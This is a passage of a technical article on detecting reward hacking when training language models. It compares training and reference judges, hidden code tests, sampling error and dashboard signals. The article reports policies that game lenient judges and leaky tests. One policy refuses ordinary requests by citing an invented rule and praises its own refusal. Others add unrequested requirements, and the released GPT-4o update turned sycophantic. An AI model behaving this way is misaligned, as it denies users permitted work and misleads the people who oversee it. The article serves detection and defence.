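The science run's reference score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Late in that run every answer reached the length limit, so some of the fall may have come from answers being cut off. That would still be a loss of quality that the training judge's scores did not reflect.

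The same thing happened with smaller models. The table compares the best reference score in each run with the mean over steps 400 to 600:

| Run | Parameters | Best reference score | Mean, steps 400–600 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 3.0 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 4.7 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 3.5 |
| Science | 8 billion | 67.5% | 50.4% | 17.1 |
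| Science | 4 billion | 63.2% | 41.6% | 21.6 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3% | 34.4% | 15.9 |

The mean reward on the training prompts over those steps was between 92% and 98% in all six runs, so a developer who saw only the training curve would have had no reason to stop.

Yang and colleagues also compared the judges criterion by criterion. In the larger model's medical answers at step 600, the training judge accepted 41.5% of criteria that the reference judge rejected, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. In science the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. Two equally lenient judges would disagree in each direction about equally often.

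The proposed remedy, rubric dropout, offers another check on the result. It removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at every step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. With about half the criteria removed, the larger science run reached a similar peak but finished near 53% instead of 46%. The same reference judge graded both runs, so its strictness alone cannot explain the difference. However, most settings had only one training run, and the corresponding medical difference of about 2 points over the late steps could be chance.

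Other experiments suggest that the two scores can diverge at different points in training. Gupta and Joshi list a mathematics run in which the reward from a trained judge diverged from the true score near step 450, and a logic run in which the true score stopped improving at about step 250. Developers therefore cannot choose a safe number of steps in advance and check only at the end.

### A panel of three judges

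A single reference judge may have odd preferences, so Mahmoud and colleagues used three from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three applied the same rubrics as the training judge. For both medical and science questions, they trained Qwen2.5-7B once with a weak training judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria before training. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on about 92% of criteria in both domains.

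Comparing total scores mixes what the policy is learning now with errors that the judge already made on the starting model's answers. The researchers therefore asked a narrower question: of the criteria for which the policy has just begun to earn credit, what share does it not deserve? For each criterion at each checkpoint, define

- N = 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise
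- J = 1 if all three panel judges reject it, and 0 otherwise
- w = the criterion's weight in the rubric

Summing over all prompts and criteria gives

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

Suppose that at step 225 the training judge credits ten criteria that it did not credit at step 200. The panel unanimously accepts five of them, unanimously rejects four, and splits two to one against the last. With equal weights, the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. The split decision counts only in the denominator, so requiring unanimity gives a more conservative measure than a majority vote, which would have given 50%. Weights can also change the rate considerably. If the four unanimously rejected criteria each had a weight of 3 and the other six each had a weight of 1, the rate would be 12/18, or 67%.

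| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate counts only credit that the policy did not have at the previous checkpoint, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the total reward was false. A criterion that the policy loses and later regains counts as new again. The starting level is a poor guide to onset. In the science run with the weak judge, 63% of new credits were wrong at the first measurement, so an alarm set at 50% would have gone off immediately. The rise over the run is more informative, and it stayed at about 25 points when the researchers repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

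The panel's total score changed less dramatically than the exploitation rate. With the weak judge, it mostly levelled off rather than collapsing. Across the three policy sizes in the medical setting, choosing a checkpoint by its training reward gave a reference reward only 0.45% to 1.81% below the best.

A separate benchmark showed clearer signs of a reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the two medical runs every 50 steps on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The weak-judge run peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain since the start. The strong-judge run reached 0.3190 at step 350 and stayed close to that level. The 1.5-point fall is small for a test of this size, but the contrast between two runs on identical prompts makes chance a less likely explanation.

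The panel's reliability depends on how closely it agrees with people. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and failures equally and reaches 100 for a perfect match. The strong training judge scored about 80, as well as the panel, while the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Although the two judges differed by only four to six points in agreement with experts, the policy exploited them to very different degrees. The answers in this test came from GPT-4 models, so the test does not establish how well the panel grades a policy that has been trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

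Having three frontier models grade every criterion at every checkpoint is also expensive, so the same researchers propose a cheaper signal that needs only the policy's probabilities.

### Hidden tests for code

For programming tasks, the natural reference is a second set of tests that training never uses. The policy earns its reward from the visible tests, and developers run the hidden tests on the same programs at each checkpoint. This requires no second judge, and the standard stays the same throughout training. Beigi and colleagues used their complete test set this way.

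Hidden tests need to check something that the visible ones miss. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares rewards from two test sets for the same beginner-level Python problems (MBPP). The original set averages 3.1 tests per problem and the extended set averages 105.4. Before training, its method estimates how leaky each problem's tests are from 16 programs that the starting model writes for that problem. Leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extended ones. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 2 of those 10 fail the extended ones, the leakiness is 20%. Developers can use this figure to find the weakest tests before a policy learns to exploit them.

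Leaky tests do not always lead to hacking. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. The policy collected some undeserved reward throughout without learning to exploit the tests, so the effect was a constant offset. The extended tests used as the reference also had errors, since inspection showed that only about half of the programs they newly rejected were wrong.

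A program can also pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one because of an ordinary bug, so Khalifa and colleagues do not count such a failure as hacking by itself. They gave a language model the program and both sets of tests, and asked it to look for signs of cheating, such as values copied from the visible tests or a function that always returns "true". They then divided the number of confirmed cheats by the number of programs that passed the visible tests. If they had divided by all programs, a model that failed every visible test would have had a hack rate of zero, even though there was no evidence that it resisted cheating.

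*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports a similar result for individual programs. A language model judge identified unambiguous hacks very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests are more useful for tracking the average over a run, where ordinary bugs add a fairly steady background, than for deciding whether a particular program cheats.

The background gap stays steady only if the tasks stay similar. *SpecBench* (2026) tests already trained coding agents on larger projects, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combine them. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. If a training run moves from short programs to long ones, the gap could therefore widen even if the policy is no more prone to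 hacking. Using a fixed set of held-out problems and splitting the results by program length helps guard against mistaking this change for hacking.

### The pattern in a production model

Most of these experiments used small models and were run for research rather than to build a product. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, reports the same pattern in commercial development. When DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward trended upwards while performance on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined.

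DeepSeek had taken some care with this reward model. It collected 66,000 preference pairs for training, compared each pair four times with the order of the answers randomised, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. For mathematics, coding and logic, it used rules and tests instead.

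This is good evidence that a major developer saw the two scores diverge and changed its training as a result, but weaker evidence about why they diverged. The reward model scored helpfulness on prompts that did not require complex reasoning, while Codeforces measures programming, so the policy could have become more helpful while losing some programming skill. A second, independent measure of helpfulness would distinguish this explanation from exploitation of the reward model.

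### How large a fall has to be

Every held-out score carries sampling noise. If the policy passes a share p of n prompts, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At a pass rate of 30% on 300 prompts, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300), or 2.6 points. A different set of 300 prompts would usually give a result between about 25% and 35%. If two checkpoints each answered a separate set of 300 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 3.7 points, and a 3-point fall like that of the larger medical model in *Rubric Dropout* would be indistinguishable from sampling noise. Rubric scores that allow partial credit also have sampling error, though they usually vary less than pass/fail results.

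Using the same prompts at both checkpoints helps considerably, because prompts that are hard at both cancel out. Only those whose result changes matter:

| | Passes later | Fails later |
|---|---|---|
| Passes earlier | 72 | 18 |
| Fails earlier | 9 | 201 |

In this invented example, the pass rate falls from 30% (90 of 300 prompts) to 27% (81 of 300). If b of the n prompts get worse and c get better, the standard error of the change is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. The standard error here is 1.7 points, less than half the 3.7 points for separate prompt sets. The 3-point fall is therefore 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the fall would be more than three standard errors.

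Early detection is even harder because the curve of Gao and colleagues is flat near its peak. If the reference score rises from 20% to 30% at the peak, a policy at 1.5 times the peak distance has lost only about 1.1 points. Even 1,000 paired prompts would barely distinguish that loss from noise at a single checkpoint. At twice the peak distance, the loss is 3.9 points, which the same test would detect easily.

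For scores that are not pass or fail, Mahmoud and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random samples of 300 from their 300 prompts, allowing repeats, and measured how much the result varied across samples. This accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation between repeated runs of the same training recipe, since they trained each configuration only once.

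Averaging scores over several answers per prompt reduces the noise from the policy's randomness. *DeepSeek-R1* describes generating between 4 and 64 answers to each test question and averaging the results. It reports that always choosing the most likely next token, which produces only one answer, made scores vary considerably between checkpoints.

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints has a similar effect and requires no extra evaluation. Yang and colleagues smoothed their curves over three checks and compared runs by their means over steps 400 to 600. They also counted the checkpoints at which one run beat another on the same prompts. However, averaging delays detection, since a mean of three checks spans 40 steps when checks are 20 steps apart.

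Measuring the fall from the best score so far tends to overstate it, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose that true quality is flat and each check has independent noise of 1.2 points, about what the paired example implies. The highest of ten checks will then be almost 2 points above the true level on average, so the next check will look like a fall of about that size. A developer can avoid this by comparing later scores with the average around the peak, or by having the best checkpoint answer the prompts again and using the new score.

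## When the comparison misleads

Using more prompts reduces sampling noise, but it does not help when the reference score is wrong or when something other than hacking moves the two scores. Developers may then miss hacking because both scores rise, or stop a healthy run because the scores separate.

### A faulty rubric shared by both judges

Comparing two judges that apply the same rubric cannot reveal what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues examined this problem in the medical run with the strong training judge, where the exploitation rate had stayed low. They had a panel of three frontier models compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

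In the rubric-free comparison, the judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first answer. They rated every answer from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | Untrained model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

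The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the penalty criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

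Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false statement. A short, accurate answer with three of the facts scores 4 out of 10. A long answer with six of the facts and several false statements scores 6, even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly.

HealthBench did not reveal the problem either, because its rubrics also give most of their weight (76.1%) to criteria that check whether content is present. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while the rubric-free judges' overall rating of its answers to the same benchmark fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

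The rubric-free judges were not neutral, however, because they were instructed to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. Medical and science experts had also checked only the panel's grading of single criteria, not these overall ratings. All three judges rated factual correctness lower after training, by 0.55 to 1.11 points. The evidence that accuracy fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that the answers became worse overall, because whether they became worse depends on how much a reader values completeness.

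### Policies that mislead the reference judge

A policy can also learn to give answers that mislead a reference judge it never trained against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. It adapts the design of Gao and colleagues, with the language model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge. The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these training judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first and had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. Policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained for up to 1,200 steps against one of these judges, while the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

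Comparing the proxy reward with the gold score revealed reward hacking when the training judges scored directly. Whatever the judge's size, the proxy reward rose, reaching the maximum of 9 in most runs, and the gold score eventually fell. With the reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, which would normally suggest that training was going well.

The researchers read about 100 answers from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, by citing an invented rule against them, then added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The gold judge's instructions already included safeguards against manipulative answers, and several attempts to strengthen them failed.

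The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It added requirements that the user hadn't set and that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

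The result depended on the training judge. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on only the gold judge's scores, without its reasoning, the gold score fell as usual. The smaller of these judges agreed with the gold judge almost as well as its counterpart that had imitated the reasoning (85.1 against 85.9 on Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100). A likely explanation is that imitating the reasoning also copies the gold judge's weaknesses, so an answer that exploits one judge exploits the other. A reference judge should therefore not have been used to produce the training judge. It should preferably also come from a different developer. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, and judges from elsewhere might have rejected these answers.

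Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. If the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation ρ, then a standard formula gives

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of three counts as 1.6.

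The gold score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Ordinary learning tends to slow down as the easy gains run out, so a late acceleration is a reason to read the model's answers. A small model outranking frontier models is another reason to read them.

### Benchmarks that miss the damage

An outside benchmark can miss hacking because it measures something else or because its judge also rewards the shortcut. Wang and colleagues tested all six of their hacked models, along with models trained without a planted bias. The first score column below gives scores on IFBench, a test of verifiable instructions, for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the medical runs.

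| Model | Benchmark for the trained task | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction following** | | | |
| Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Lexical | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| **Medical** | | | |
| Untrained | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Lexical | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
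| Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

Every hacked model scored lower on its own task's benchmark than the model trained without a bias, by 3.0 to 11.3 points. On Arena-Hard, four of the six hacked models matched that model to within 0.1 points or beat it. The instruction-following model that had learned self-praise had the worst IFBench score and the best Arena-Hard score in its group. IFBench checks verifiable instructions, so praise cannot help an answer pass, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model judging Arena-Hard gives higher scores to the hacked patterns.

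Comparing a hacked model with the untrained model can also mislead. Two of the three hacked medical models still beat the untrained model on HealthBench, so testing before and after training would have shown a small improvement. The loss appears only against a model trained on an unbiased reward, which developers do not have in an ordinary run. The nearest substitute is the best earlier checkpoint of the same run. Each setting had a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

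### A released model that passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began rolling it back three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

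The A/B tests were a poor reference because they relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the reward. A model that learns to win approval can do well on both the reward and the tests, whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no training curves with it, so the case is better evidence that the checks failed than of what caused the behaviour.

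### Gaps that open without hacking

Errors in the other direction are less dramatic but can waste a good run. One cause is overfitting, when a policy learns its training prompts too specifically. If a developer compares the training reward with a reference score on held-out prompts, the gap combines two differences:

gap = (proxy on training prompts − proxy on held-out prompts) + (proxy on held-out prompts − reference on held-out prompts)

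The first bracket measures how much worse the policy does on unfamiliar prompts, and the second how far the judges disagree. In this invented run, the total gap grows from 16 to 30 points:

| Step | Proxy, training prompts | Proxy, held-out prompts | Reference, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 58 | 44 |
| 400 | 80 | 65 | 50 |

The first bracket grows from 2 to 15 points and the second only from 14 to 15, so overfitting causes nearly all of the widening. More varied prompts might help this run, but a better judge would not. The effect can be large in practice. Late in the larger medical run of the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the training judge's scores were about 20 points or more higher on the training prompts than on the held-out benchmark.

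A change in the mix of prompts can even produce the classic pattern of a rising proxy and a falling reference when the policy has not changed. Suppose a policy scores 60 on the proxy and 55 on the reference for factual questions, and 80 on the proxy and 50 on the reference for requests for advice. If the share of advice requests grows from 20% to 80%, the average proxy score rises from 64 to 76 and the average reference score falls from 54 to 51. As with programs of different lengths, the remedy is to keep the prompts fixed or to plot each type separately.

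Pooling different prompts can also hide a real problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all their prompts, answers with higher rubric scores seemed to contain no more false claims than others, or fewer, because hard prompts had produced both low scores and many errors. Once they subtracted each prompt's average, higher scores went with more false claims.

A reference score close to its maximum has little room to rise. If a policy already earns full marks on 270 of 300 reference prompts, solving half of the remaining 30 raises the reference score by only 5 percentage points. The proxy score may rise by much more over the same steps if its prompts are harder. This ceiling effect can explain a reference score that levels off near the top, but not one that falls. To test for it, developers can plot both scores for just the prompts the policy had not solved at an early checkpoint, or switch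 to a harder reference set.

### Gains from a meaningless reward

A reference score can rise even when the reward measures nothing useful. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 points of that gain depended on correct rewards.

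A rising reference score can hide reward hacking. If a policy gains 10 points by producing answers in a more suitable format and loses 5 by exploiting the judge, its reference score still rises by 5, and a developer who saw only the reference curve would conclude that the reward was working.

Researchers disagree about where the gains come from. *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits the rise in a token's probability to a fixed proportion. With a limit of 20%, one update can raise a probability of 0.80 to 0.96, but a probability of 0.05 only to 0.06. Random rewards could therefore strengthen habits that the model already has. One such habit was reasoning through problems by writing code, which was associated with higher accuracy. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that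 did this rose from about 65% to more than 90% under spurious rewards.

Memorisation is another possible source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the same model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but never did so on a newer benchmark. The researchers then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, because the untrained model did better without the official chat template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account and identifies particular layers where the network switches from reasoning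 to recall.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach the model anything directly, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, which memorisation by Qwen's mathematics models cannot explain. They also cite experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement. The question remains open, but a developer can guard against all the proposed causes by training a control run with random rewards and testing both runs on problems newer than the model.

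### Telling the cases apart

A rubric-free comparison tests for a faulty rubric. Without using the rubric, a judge compares the current checkpoint's answers with those from an earlier one and rates accuracy, relevance and overall quality. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so 300 prompts take 600 comparisons per judge. If the rubric score rises while the rubric-free ratings fall, the rubric probably needs new criteria, and a stronger judge would not be enough. The judge's instructions should not favour short or long answers. Repeating the comparison on pairs of similar length helps to distinguish a loss of quality from a bias against long answers.

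A second reference judge, from an unrelated developer, tests whether the policy has found a weakness in one judge. If the two judges disagree about the direction of change, at least one is wrong, and someone needs to read the answers. Agreement is less conclusive because judges share errors. Where the task allows it, one reference should be a program that checks results, since persuasive wording cannot influence it.

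Fresh prompts help identify overfitting and memorisation. Developers can generate new problems automatically, as Wu and colleagues did for arithmetic, or write new questions for open-ended tasks, and then score the answers with both the training judge and the reference. If the proxy score drops sharply on the fresh prompts but the gap between the two judges' scores stays about the same, overfitting is the more likely explanation. If the gap widens on fresh prompts too, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge in general.

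None of these checks replaces reading the answers, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered that one of their high-scoring policies was refusing to do its task. The sample need not be large. If a share p of answers contains a shortcut, the chance that n randomly chosen answers all lack it is (1 − p)^n. A random sample of 100 answers therefore has a 95% chance of including a shortcut at least once if it occurs in 3% of answers, while a sample of 20 has the same chance only if the shortcut occurs in about 14%. Whoever reads the answers should compare early and late answers to the same prompts, and should know the subject well enough to notice false claims.

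Their observations also have to count in the decision. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

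## Signals that need no second judge

Teams that cannot afford a reference judge, or have none better than the one they train with, can still compute signals from the policy's own probabilities, from the curves that training software already logs, or from how the reward changes when answers are altered. Most of these signals measure how much the policy has changed, which also happens in healthy training. The useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that compare a hacking run with one whose policy changed without hacking.

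### The self-internalization gap

For rubric-based training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs only the policy and the rubric. It compares the policy with itself, once with the rubric in its prompt and once without. At each checkpoint, a developer does the following:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt, with an instruction to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and have the policy write ten answers to each of 300 fixed questions.
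2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Compute the same average for the same answer with only the question in the prompt, as in training.
4. Subtract and average over all 3,000 answers:

gap = mean of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote these answers with the rubric in view and they are usually less likely without it. Its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. A gap of zero would mean the rubric makes no difference.

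Suppose an answer has four tokens:

| Token | Probability with rubric | Without rubric, early | Without rubric, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At the early checkpoint, the differences are ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69, 0, ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 and 0, so the gap is −2.08/4, or −0.52. At the later checkpoint, the gap is −0.13. Removing the rubric made the average token about 0.59 times as likely at the early checkpoint and 0.88 times as likely at the later one. The policy has moved towards writing without the rubric what it used to write only when shown the rubric.

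This can track quality only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this by having their reference panel grade such answers at ten checkpoints in each of the two runs with the weak training judge. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above any score the policy achieved without the rubric, so the target was nearly fixed. When the policy learns to exploit the judge instead of meeting the criteria, it should stop approaching that target or move away from it.

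In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run. With the weak judge it peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or reversed, while the training reward went on rising almost to the last checkpoint. The medical experiment gave similar results with larger policies:

| Policy (medical, weak judge) | Peak of the gap | Peak of the panel's score |
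|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| 14 billion | Step 200 | Step 200 |
| 32 billion | Step 325 | Step 400 |

In these three runs, the checkpoint with the highest gap scored at most 0.13% below the panel's best score. The checkpoint chosen by training reward scored up to 1.81% below it, so the practical benefit of choosing by the gap was small here.

The peaks are better evidence than the correlations, because two curves that both climb early in a run will correlate strongly even if they have little else in common. Only the runs with the weak judge test the peaks properly, because with the strong judge everything, including the training reward, peaked near the end. That leaves two main runs and the two larger policies. Each configuration had one training run, so nobody knows how much the peaks would shift on a repeat. A disagreement of up to 100 steps is also large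 in runs of fewer than 500 steps. And a peak can be recognised only after the curve has fallen for a few checks.

The signal does not protect against a faulty rubric, because the rubric defines the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric. The method also requires a policy that follows a rubric well when given one. Checking this requires some grading by a trusted judge, though a single check before training would catch the worst cases.

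### The curves on the dashboard

KL divergence, entropy, answer length and the spread of rewards are very easy to record. Developers often check them first when a run seems wrong, but each can change in the same way during a healthy run.

#### KL divergence

KL divergence from the starting model rises whenever a policy learns something, whether or not it is a shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems with and without a loophole. The loophole was the correct answer, which appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. The model with the loophole learned to copy the answer, while the other had to solve the problems. KL divergence and the length of the written reasoning changed in similar ways in both runs, so a developer could not have identified the cheating model from these curves alone.

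#### Entropy

Entropy often falls when a policy settles on a template. In Yang and colleagues' science experiment, average entropy over steps 300 to 600 was 0.295 for the policy trained on the full rubric, 0.347 with rubric dropout, and 0.356 with a variant that drops similar criteria together. The full-rubric policy's late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which is consistent with its lower entropy. The medical runs had the same order but smaller differences.

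The difference is real, but it would have made a poor alarm. Entropy at single steps was so noisy that Yang and colleagues averaged it over 300 steps, and the reference score had already peaked near step 200, before that window began. The fall of about 15% is also visible only in comparison with the dropout runs, so a developer with a single run could not have known that 0.295 was low.

Entropy can fall even when there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training three small models from different families on random rewards, with the usual symmetric clipping limits. Entropy declined in all three because the algorithm itself was narrowing the policy's choices. It also declined under every reward distribution the researchers tried on one of the models.

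*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) compares two versions of a reward for finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. With a reward for the answer alone, responses quickly became shorter and entropy dropped sharply. With an added reward for format, length and entropy stayed much higher. Despite the different curves, the two policies reached similar accuracy and seemed to rely on similar heuristics. Nearly every response from the second policy contained Python code, but the policy did not work through the code to get its result.

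#### Answer length

Answer length is a useful signal when the scorer is known to favour long answers, but in general answers can get either longer or shorter as a policy collapses. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports on policies trained to program with a reward based on their own token-level entropy instead of on tests. In one run, accuracy peaked at 15.8% at step 20 and then fell to 8.3%, while answers grew to about 8,174 tokens, the maximum. In two other runs, accuracy fell from about 15% to 13% and answers shrank to under 1,400 tokens. Adding a KL penalty to the first kind of run made answers collapse to short lengths instead of long ones, but did not improve final accuracy.

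Steady growth is no easier to interpret. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the average answer grew by these factors:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Within each domain, answers grew more with the weak judge. But the medical run with the strong judge grew more than the science run with the weak one, so no single threshold on growth would separate the judges. (The table also rules out length as the explanation for the self-internalization gap, which closed further in the runs where answers grew less.)

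An abrupt change in answer length is at least a good reason to check the training log. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy that learned to reason about two research ideas and then pick the better one. Late in training, at around 23,000 steps, its answers suddenly became very long and the reward collapsed. The answers then shrank to nine tokens, because the policy had dropped its reasoning and was writing only the label and the required format. The reward recovered to its old level, so comparing it before and after the episode would not have revealed the change. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking. That is debatable, because the labels were as accurate as before, and the policy fell short only if the developers also wanted reasons.

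#### The spread of rewards

The spread has a simple relation to the hack rate. If a share p of answers earns a bonus b and the answers otherwise score the same, the standard deviation is

b × √(p × (1 − p))

With a bonus of 0.5, the spread rises from 0.15 when 10% of answers use the shortcut to a peak of 0.25 at 50%, then falls back to 0.15 at 90%. Honest learning on a pass/fail task gives a curve of the same shape, with the pass rate in place of the shortcut's share and a reward of 1 in place of the bonus. A hump in the spread therefore shows that some behaviour has gone from rare to common, but not which one.

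A small spread in rewards late in training is equally ambiguous. In Yang and colleagues' larger medical runs, the mean training reward ended between 97.6% and 98.0%, with and without dropout. Rewards between 0 and 1 that average 0.98 cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.98 × 0.02), or 0.14. All these runs must therefore have had a small spread, although they differed in how badly they exploited the judge.

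More elaborate statistics of the reward detect hacking somewhat better than chance. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) used ten of them, including the mean, variance, skewness and sudden jumps, to build a detector for reward tampering in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. On episodes from games and simulated control tasks, the detector had an area under the curve of 0.763, which is the probability that it ranks a random hacked episode above a random normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. This was the lowest figure among their six detectors, though each detector faced a different kind of hacking.

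### Rewriting the answer

A developer can test what the reward responds to instead of watching the policy. If an answer loses its high score when the developer removes its bullet points but leaves the content unchanged, the score depended on the bullet points. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) turn this idea into a procedure called the Evaluator Stress Test, which uses the training judge and doesn't need a better one.

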